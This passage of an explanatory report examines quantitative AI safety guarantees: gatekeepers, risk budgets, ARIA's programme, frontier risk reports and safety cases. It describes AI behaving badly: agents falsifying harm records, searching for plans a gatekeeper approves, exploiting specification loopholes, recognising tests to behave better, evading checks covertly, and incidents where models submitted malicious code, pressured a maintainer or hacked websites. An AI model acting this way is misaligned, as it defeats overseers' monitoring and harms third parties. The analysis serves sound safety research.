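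This guarantee covers every action at every time and doesn't require independent data. For independent data, a simpler rule uses the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. In the table, that theory is D, so the estimate is again 60%. This rule is certain to work once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is needed.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list. A complete and correct theory of the world would be too large to write down, and Bengio and colleagues list the use of partial theories as an open problem.

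Another difficulty is that the gatekeeper learns about harm from records. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theory that an action causes harm from the theory that it causes a record of harm. If an agent succeeded in falsifying the records, the evidence would favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a low enough cut-off, the gatekeeper will probably keep both theories until the first attempt at falsification, and it can block that attempt if the specification counts tampering as harm.

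### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten features that were either present or absent, and a hidden list determined which features paid. The agent could pull up to 25 times and learned about the hidden list from its winnings. If a single payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous.

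The experiment included 10,000 games for each setting. A gatekeeper with access to the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions when its risk limit was strict. When the limit allowed a 10% risk per pull, explosions were common even though every estimate was correct, because 25 pulls at 10% each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The cautious rule's results depended heavily on its cut-off. With a cut-off near 1, it rarely refused a pull and the machine often exploded. It refused almost every pull when the cut-off was near 0, so there were few explosions but little reward. At cut-offs in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a gatekeeper that averaged the theories.

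There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all with equal starting weight, so the theorem requires a cut-off below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000, for 95% confidence. With a cut-off this low, the gatekeeper would probably refuse nearly everything. At higher cut-offs, the estimates were still at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because the rule overestimated the risk of fairly safe pulls. For pulls with a 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk.

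A real gatekeeper would have far more data than 25 pulls, which would rule out more of the false theories. It would also start with far more than 1,024 theories, so the true one might start with a tiny weight.

### A million small risks

Suppose a gatekeeper allows each action up to a one in a million chance of harm, and an agent takes a million actions that each carry the maximum risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. An agent that acts once a second would take a million actions in about 12 days. To keep the total risk to 1%, the operator can limit each of the million actions to a risk of 10^-8. By the union bound, the total stays within 1% even if the risks are not independent.

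If the risks are related, the chance of any harm can be much lower than 63%, but harm that does occur can occur many times. Suppose every action uses the same ingredient, and the only risk is a one in a million chance that it is poisonous. The chance of any harm is then one in a million, but if the ingredient is poisonous, all million actions cause harm. The expected number of harms is one whether the risks are independent or related in this way.

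Dividing the 1% equally among actions is wasteful, because most actions carry hardly any risk. The operator could instead add up the actions' estimated risks and stop the agent when the sum reaches 1%. If 990,000 routine actions have a risk of one in a billion each, they use up about a tenth of the 1%. The other 10,000 actions can then have a risk of 9 × 10^-7 each, which is nearly the original limit. The overall risk stays within 1% even if the agent chooses later actions in response to earlier results, as long as no estimate is too low given what has happened so far.

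A limit on each action's risk can also be set by weighing the action's value against the cost of the harm. If an action is worth $10 and the harm would cost $1 billion, the action is worth taking when its risk is below 10^-8, however many other actions there are. A regulator may still want to cap the total risk, because the people who gain the $10 are often not those who would suffer the harm. An equal limit per action also requires a definition of an action, since an agent could get a larger risk allowance by splitting one transfer into several, as an analyst could by splitting an aircraft's failure conditions.

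### Limiting a whole course of action

The same problem arises in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an AI that only estimates probabilities. The paper calls the predictor disinterested because its developers would never reward it in training for the effects of its predictions. A gatekeeper would use it to compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if the system abstains. A separate limit would apply to the risk of harm from everything the system releases while in use, compared with releasing nothing.

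Both limits are in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. An increase of 0.1 in the log-odds raises the odds by about 10.5%. An answer at this limit raises a one in a million chance of harm to 1.1 in a million, but it raises a 10% chance to 10.9%, an increase nearly 90,000 times as large. An authority that sets a limit in log-odds should therefore work out how much the limit lets the probability of each kind of harm rise.

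Small increases in log-odds can also add up. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 and the increases accumulate, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues accept that answers that pass individually could together exceed the overall limit. They say the operator must check or assume that this doesn't happen. They suggest dividing the overall limit among the answers as a risk budget, but leave the method to future work.

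Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that would break the overall limit despite the gatekeeper. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the training target about equally well. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. They expect the product to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which the training doesn't reward.

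For example, a mental health chatbot might cause widespread harm only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^-20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and their theorem rightly doesn't assume independence. A single flaw, such as always predicting that agreeing with a user is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors, in which case the share could be as high as 1%.

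They also say that neither number in the theorem can be calculated directly in practice, so a regulator has nothing to compare with an acceptable failure rate. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data. It also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, which would be false for an AI that controls a ventilator.

### Contracts between the layers of an agent

Risks add up within a single task as well. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent built on a language model needs at least three checks, because the information each one needs becomes available at a different time. Their example is a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if necessary and not disturb anyone's rest.

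Before the robot observes its surroundings, the user layer compares the robot's plan with the instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer then uses sensor data to check whether the robot may work in the current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, the functional layer controls its speed and force, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

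Each layer has a contract, which states that if some assumption holds, the layer will keep its guarantee with at least a given probability. The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. If each of the three guarantees holds with 99% probability, all of them hold with probability at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97,

by the union bound. An operator with more data can get an exact figure by multiplying the probability that the first guarantee holds, the probability that the second holds given the first, and the probability that the third holds given both.

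The robot is safe only if every layer works, so a better functional layer can't make up for a bad plan. Shared faults make backups, such as two pumps in a reactor, less reliable, but they make these layers more likely to all work at once. If one fault in the language model made all three layers fail on the same tasks, all three would work 99% of the time, which is better than the 97% bound.

A 97% chance of safety per task would be far too low, because a robot that does 10,000 tasks a year could fail on 300 of them. Keeping the yearly risk to 1% would require each layer to fail at most once in three million tasks. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take nine million tasks without a failure. The formula may not even apply, because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it. Bensalem and colleagues consider this estimation problem unsolved,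 and the operator would have to estimate the probabilities again after changing the language model. They also admit that a layer could satisfy its contract by blocking everything.

### Agents that search for approved actions

If the gatekeeper blocks an agent's plan, the agent can propose another. Suppose the agent has 10,000 possible plans, of which 100 are dangerous. The gatekeeper approves every safe plan and mistakenly approves each dangerous one with probability 2%. A plan drawn at random from the approved ones has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being dangerous.

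Now suppose that the dangerous plans are also the most profitable, and that the agent tries plans in order of profit until the gatekeeper approves one. If the gatekeeper's mistakes are independent, it has an 87% chance of approving a dangerous plan, which the agent will then carry out. The agent doesn't have to want to cause harm or know which plans are dangerous. The gatekeeper would still look excellent in a test on random plans, because it judges 99.98% of them correctly.

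The number of attempts matters as much as the accuracy of each check, as with rejected lots of shells. If the operator lets the agent submit only one plan and has a person take over after a refusal, the chance of approving a dangerous plan falls from 87% to 2%.

The theorem about alarming theories covers all actions at once, so an agent couldn't defeat an exact calculation by searching through possible actions. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the theories' weights, and the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. The 2026 paper doesn't cover hostile queries to the predictor.

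The specification can have loopholes too. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which normally tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it (Goodhart's law). If a specification measured harm by hospital admissions, for instance, an AI could meet it by making hospitals harder to reach. They recommend specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so it gains nothing by optimising the measure further.

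### When the world model is wrong

None of the gatekeeper's checks cover a danger that its world model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that a verifier has proved safe for n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they calculate that the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1/10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

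The formula suits errors that occur anew at each step, such as sensor faults. But an omission from the model lasts until somebody notices it, so a stricter limit on each action does little good, as with Strigini's wrongly certified aircraft. If there is a 10% chance that the model omits something that will certainly cause harm, the total risk is at least 10% whatever the limit per action. The operator would do better to work on finding omissions.

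Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. He adds that a verifier would also need detailed data about the current state of the world. He points out that engineers verified the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance but proved nothing about the physical landing.

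Dalrymple and colleagues hope for DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers might well prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list, but proving that it never makes anything harmful would require knowing what every possible sequence does in the body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says modelling biology this well would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

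Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world were predictable, so accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a gatekeeper's model has to cover every plan the AI might propose, in a form people can audit.

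Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Modellers can therefore allow for a wider range of events than will really occur, and a plan that is safe across the whole range is safe in reality.

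A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could do this for human psychology. That seems to me the hardest case for the proposal, because a range wide enough to include everything people might do would include somebody reacting disastrously to almost any message. The verifier would block nearly every message, as the gatekeeper for the slot machine blocked nearly every pull. For a power grid, engineers may be able to find a range that includes everything the grid might do but is still narrow enough to be useful.

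Ammann also relies on monitoring. If observations stop matching the model, the operator can switch to a simpler backup controller, and the verifier may only have to show that the backup could still recover over the next two steps. The guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to keep checking the model, although another commenter on the same post objected that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The main difficulty is recovery, because although a robot can brake, some actions, such as sending an email that reveals a password, can't be undone.

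### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out in 2024 to demonstrate a working gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned to use frontier AI models to help experts write world models, to search for proofs and to train controllers that a verifier could check. Human teams would audit the world models, and groups of affected people would help set the acceptable risk. A typical specification would limit the chance that the controller harmed someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

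The first demonstration was to be in a narrow field such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that success would help persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. The plan also allowed developers to use the verifier during training, so that a controller wouldn't try actions the verifier would reject. That saves computation but could teach the controller to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

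ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine learning work but cancelled it in 2025, before choosing a team for the main phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would soon be developed without ARIA's funding, and that he would probably have selected no team.

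By May 2026 Ammann was directing the programme, and she published a new plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains the change by saying that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools that help AI agents write formal models and machine-checked proofs. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

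ARIA cancelled the work before anyone had tested the full design, so neither reason is evidence that gatekeepers fail. The bet on rapid progress looks sound so far, since AI was writing machine-checked proofs millions of lines long by November 2026. As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on whether the specification and the assumptions are right, and Ammann wants tools that help people audit both. She still hopes to move on to systems such as power grids, where a certificate would cover the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

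According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the £59 million programme is accepting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Its designers would need a model of computers and network traffic, which is far easier to write than a model of people. The firewall could stop an AI, or a person using one, from breaking into a power station, but it wouldn't help an operator decide whether to let an AI agent send an email.

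## Releasing frontier AI models when the risk estimate rests on judgement

Companies release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, without a certified failure rate. They test a model, add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The tests produce numbers, but they usually describe the remaining risk in words such as "low".

### From test results to a release decision

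OpenAI's decision about its model Astra began with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, concludes that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI required stronger safeguards. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's tests measured what Astra can do, but the chance of a disaster also depends on who tries to cause one, how well the safeguards work and how well the targets defend themselves.

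Anthropic tries to judge that chance in a series of risk reports. The first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), covers four dangers and focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Danger | Main grounds for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that uses it | No sign of dangerous, coherent goals; Anthropic monitors internal use | Very low but not negligible |
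| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | The model does long software tasks well but is far from automating research | Very low |
| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | The model knows a lot of biology and chemistry, but has strong safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new weapons of this kind | The model is not yet capable enough to help them | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

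Anthropic's tests showed that the model had a high level of knowledge about known weapons, so the company ran filters to block dangerous answers. It also paid outsiders to look for ways round the filters, vetted users who wanted exemptions, and guarded the model against theft. Other people could repeat much of this testing. The final step, from the evidence to a risk estimate of "very low but not negligible", is a judgement, and the report's summary gives no probability range for that estimate.

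Anthropic concluded from the four ratings that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Readers can't check this comparison without numbers. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a year's deployment would bring benefits worth $5 billion. Deployment is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe that year, and "very low" could describe a probability above or below that.

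Anthropic also distinguishes the risk that its own models add from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose ten companies offer models that are equally useful to an attacker, and together these models create a 1% yearly chance of a disaster. Withdrawing one company's models would hardly change that chance, so each company can truthfully report that it adds almost no risk. A regulator who judged each company only by the risk it adds would approve all ten.

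### Multiplying words

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks one of these judgements, about the risk from misalignment, into three parts. A model is misaligned if something in its internal computation could affect its behaviour and would strike a fully informed person as unethical, illegal or otherwise objectionable. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that its models have it, the expected harm if they do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes through the report's argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

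Most of these factors are expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up in many situations, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the harm if the models did have it. One reader might take this to mean a 1% probability with 60% of the harm prevented, which gives an expected harm of 0.4% of the full amount. Another might take it to mean 10% and 50%, which gives 5%. Both readings use the words in an ordinary way, yet the second estimate is more than 12 times the first.

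Anthropic concludes from four arguments that such misalignment is "very unlikely", although two of them support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Several independent arguments can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them. If a reviewer starts with a 20% probability of such misalignment, and each of the four arguments divides the odds by three, she ends at about 0.3%.

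But these arguments may all fail together, because they all assume that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's checks on purpose. Anthropic accepts that if this assumption is false, many of the other claims fail too. Suppose the reviewer still sees a 10% chance that it is false, in which case the four arguments would leave her estimate at 20%. Her overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.3%. This is the same problem as a common-cause failure in a machine, and the remedy is similar. Anthropic needs some evidence that would still count if the models could hide what they were doing.

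Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It raised the rating because several incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it uncertain, and senior staff disagreed about whether to raise it. The change was reasonable, because expected harm includes the harm that would follow if the arguments were wrong, as with Strigini's wrongly certified aircraft. Mowshowitz also prefers "low", pointing out that Anthropic gives that rating to the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, and the total risk could hardly be lower than one part of it.

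### What people understand by "very low"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Some organisations define probability terms, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "extremely unlikely" to mean a probability of at most 5%, while the FAA uses "extremely improbable" to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Readers used to aviation and readers used to climate science could therefore interpret the same risk report with estimates that differ by a factor of millions.

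Publishing a scale in a separate document doesn't solve this. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed IPCC sentences to people in 24 countries, who took the probability words to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers came closer to the official scale when the sentence itself included the range. Anthropic could print a range beside each rating, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year". The range would still rest on judgement, but a critic could say which end was wrong, and a later report could show whether the estimate had changed.

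A range depends on the assumptions behind it, and one assumption behind Anthropic's February rating for known weapons was false. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people, many of them outside contractors, gave feedback on models. These people had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have revealed the problem. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised the rating from "very low" to "low".

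Anthropic then used an AI model to search the exchanges, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and contractors hired to try to make the models misbehave had produced 378. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from such exercises, and found no clear misuse. If the 30 came from the 378, finding no misuse in them is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 34 cases among the 378. Anthropic also thinks that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got this kind of contractor job. Reading all 378 would have been a small task compared with the importance of knowing whether any contained misuse.

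Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the assumptions behind each estimate, with the evidence for each assumption and the analysts' confidence in it. "The filters run on all traffic" would have been an obvious entry, and a reviewer could have asked how Anthropic knew. The list would also show which ratings to revisit after an incident. No list can include an assumption that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic concluded from the episode that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

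### What outside reviewers add

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed sections of both reports. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it found several supporting claims weak. However, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the February report does not adequately support its "very low" rating for that risk.

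METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. So a developer and a reviewer can both call the risk low but disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold at which the developer promised to act.

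METR was more confident about sabotage risk in March because by then the public had used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have this evidence before the first release, and it rules out only frequent disasters. If a model would cause a catastrophe once in ten years on average, the chance of five weeks without one is 99%.

A review is also limited by the reviewers' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. For the November review of automated research, METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing. The newer terms are better because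 readers can tell whether the published version leaves out something important.

Anthropic also had its model Claude Mythos 5 review the August report's section on misalignment, and gave it access to internal documents and messages. In 24 minutes the model found that one part was more reassuring than the full record justified, and it objected to Anthropic's removal of an informative incident. These criticisms were useful, but a Claude model reviewing a report on Claude models may share the flaws that the report is supposed to detect, much as lean4lean shared the official Lean checker's bug. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, could have demanded an outside audit of the whole report but had not done so.

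### When a model recognises the test

Developers infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. This inference fails if the model can recognise tests and behaves better in them. If a model passes 3,000 tests without misbehaving, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses. But if it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 were informative, and the limit rises to one in 100. The evidence may be weaker still, because tests of the most dangerous scenarios are often the most artificial and so the easiest to recognise.

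Test recognition matters most in dangerous models, because a well-behaved model passes whether or not it recognises the test. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model that can't recognise tests would pass them 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.2%. If a dangerous model recognises most tests and passes 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 1.8%, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

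The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, faced this problem after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how researchers replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested.

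The second result has two possible explanations, and the attack rate alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Suppose an old model attacks in 20% of runs and never mentions a test, while a new one attacks in 5% of runs and mentions a test in 75%. If the new model attacks only when it doesn't suspect a test, all its attacks fall in the 25% of runs where it doesn't mention one. It attacks in 20% of those runs, so it would be no safer than the old model in real use. If its attacks are spread evenly over all runs, it would attack a quarter as often as the old model. Researchers should therefore publish separate attack rates for runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't, although a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

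Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic can also monitor its staff's ordinary use of a model, which is not a test. Mowshowitz agrees that this is valuable but doubts that Anthropic would notice every problem. In one evaluation, he writes, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI.

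### Putting numbers on the risk

Some researchers want to replace verbal descriptions of risk with estimates like those made for nuclear reactors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method can't transfer unchanged. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a reactor's pumps and valves. An AI system might also satisfy its objective in a way its designers never considered, which a pump can't do.

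Their version begins with a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from the system to possible harms, and also work backwards from harms to the abilities that would make them possible. They then place each risk in a band, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and record their reasons. Bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows as risks are added together. Thirty separate risks in that band total between 0.3% and 3%, so an authority with a limit of 1% still couldn't decide.

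Malcolm Murray and his colleagues try to be more precise by modelling particular scenarios, as Jackson and colleagues describe. For a cyberattack, they estimate how many groups attempt it each year, the chance that they complete each step, and the damage if they succeed. They start with historical data on attacks without AI. Experts then judge how much a model with a given score on a standard test would raise each number, and a computer combines the experts' ranges by drawing thousands of random values from them. A companion study found that AI helped attackers in every type of attack it examined, by giving them new abilities or letting them attack more often.

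Few people know enough about both AI and weapons or hacking to make these judgements. Forecasters with a good general record may help, but nobody has shown that they can judge how a test score translates into success at one step of an attack. Murray's team also tried using language models as the experts. The models are cheap to run and their estimates are sometimes close to people's, but they reproduce the biases of their training data, and it is awkward to rely on AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are.

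A third approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each uncertain quantity depends on the quantities that influence it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is very good at hacking. If it is, an attacker who uses it has a 60% chance of completing each of two steps, and otherwise a 10% chance. The average chance for one step is 25%, so an analyst who treated the steps as independent would multiply 25% by 25% and put the chance of completing both at about 6%. The network includes the model's hacking ability as a shared cause of success at both steps, which raises the estimate to 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.7 × 0.1², or 11.5%.

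Krystal Jackson and several co-authors have proposed using Bayesian networks to assess cyber risk. The networks would include both attacks and defences, and would calculate the probability that a threat crosses a limit at which a regulator would pause deployment or order an audit. But a quantity with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and data exist for hardly any of them. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent loops, such as defenders responding to an attack and attackers responding to the defence.

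### How uncertainty grows along a chain

Suppose analysts want to know how often a new model will contribute to a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. They make five estimates, and think each could be too high or too low by a factor of about three. These numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt such an attack each year | 20 | 7 to 60 |
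| Share that would use this model | 30% | 10% to 90% |
| Share of those that get round its safeguards | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Extra chance of success that the model gives them | 5% | 1.7% to 15% |
| Share of successful attacks that cost over $1 billion | 1% | 0.3% to 3% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.0003 per year, or about one such attack every 3,300 years. The uncertainty in this result depends on how the errors in the estimates are related. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. If experts who overestimate one quantity also tend to overestimate the rest, the errors compound.

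| Relation between the errors | Uncertainty in the result | Range for the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | A factor of 12 either way | 1 in 39,000 to 1 in 290 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | A factor of 70 | 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 47 |
| All rise and fall together | A factor of 243 | 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 14 |

If the limit is one such attack in 1,000 years, the best estimate is well within it. If the errors are independent, the expected rate is higher, because high values raise the average more than low ones reduce it. At about one attack in 1,100 years, it only just passes. With correlated errors, the model could easily fail. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Somebody would have to estimate how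 each pair of quantities is related, and five quantities have ten pairs while ten have 45, so adding detail can make an estimate less reliable.

The chain is much more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating the total risk. If a better filter halves the share of groups that get round the safeguards, it halves the total, whatever the other four numbers are. Engineers found the same with the 1975 reactor study, which was better for ranking dangers than for estimating their combined risk.

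### Questions that experts have not settled

The paper by Jackson and colleagues grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, who disagreed about how detailed risk models should be and how to combine several of them. One of their concerns, which seems particularly serious for release decisions, is that analysts can model only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so their total tends to be a lower bound on the risk. A regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough needs an upper bound, and adding scenarios only raises the lower bound.

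Nobody can check the total risk estimates against experience, because the catastrophes have not happened, but researchers can check parts of a risk model. For example, they can give novices a hacking task with or without an AI model and measure how much the AI helps, which tests one of the risk model's estimates. They can also vary each input to see how much it changes the result. If an uncertain input hardly matters, analysts can spend their time on the others.

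The participants generally thought that analysts should update a risk model whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on fixed dates. They also wanted developers to be audited by different organisations from those that advise them. They were less sure how to persuade companies to disclose unfixed dangers, because disclosure may expose them to lawsuits. Legal protection for good-faith disclosures would help, as long as it did not protect companies that disclose a danger and then ignore it.

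### Limits on capability or on risk

Developers that set thresholds usually base them on capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare these with limits on the risk itself, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, because a company that sets one in advance can't later talk itself into accepting more risk. But they think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide releases. They recommend that companies define an acceptable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

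The invented chain of estimates shows how this could work. With every other number at its best estimate, the yearly rate of billion-dollar attacks is 0.006 times the extra chance of success that the model gives attackers. To keep the rate below one in 1,000, that extra chance must stay below 17 percentage points. The developer can then measure the extra chance in experiments with volunteers, without having to settle how many criminal groups there are.

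However, this only moves the uncertainty into the threshold. If the other four numbers are each uncertain by a factor of three, with independent errors, the right threshold could be nine times lower, at about two percentage points, or so high that no model would reach it. A capability threshold makes the daily decision easier, but it protects people only as well as the risk estimate used to set it. Many published thresholds aren't based on an explicit risk estimate.

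Developers can also change their thresholds. Three new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds, took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Without a stated acceptable risk, outsiders can't tell whether the new wording measures the danger better or the company has decided to accept more danger. Mowshowitz expects that any leading developer will rewrite a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

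Others want public authorities to set the intolerable level of risk, as Levy and Perl propose for AI systems in general. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set it, since the public would bear most of the harm. They also list the objections that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that any number involves a contested choice about how much safety to give up for the benefits of AI.

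The first objection is strong while estimates remain as loose as the one for billion-dollar attacks, because a developer could pass or fail the same model by choosing different assumptions that look honest. An authority could reduce the problem by having someone other than the developer make the estimate, and by stating whether the limit applies to the expected risk or to the upper end of the range. The second objection applies equally to decisions made without a number, because a company that releases a model accepts some risk on everyone's behalf.

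### Safety cases for AI

A safety case could bring the tests, estimates and safeguards together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments to justify putting a system into use. Jackson and colleagues see risk models and safety cases as complementary. A risk model can supply probabilities as evidence, and the safety case sets out how they support the decision.

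OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company says it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour can emerge each time models become more capable. In the meantime, it wants developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This is earlier than most safety checks, which makes sense because models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into the Hugging Face platform during an evaluation.

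Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, stresses that there is little to verify until somebody produces the evidence. An auditor can check that a document cites the tests it claims to cite, but if no test can detect a model that hides its abilities, auditing the document will not produce one. Funding for auditors and funding for better experiments are therefore not substitutes, and the experiments may be the greater need at present.

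### What the rules ask for

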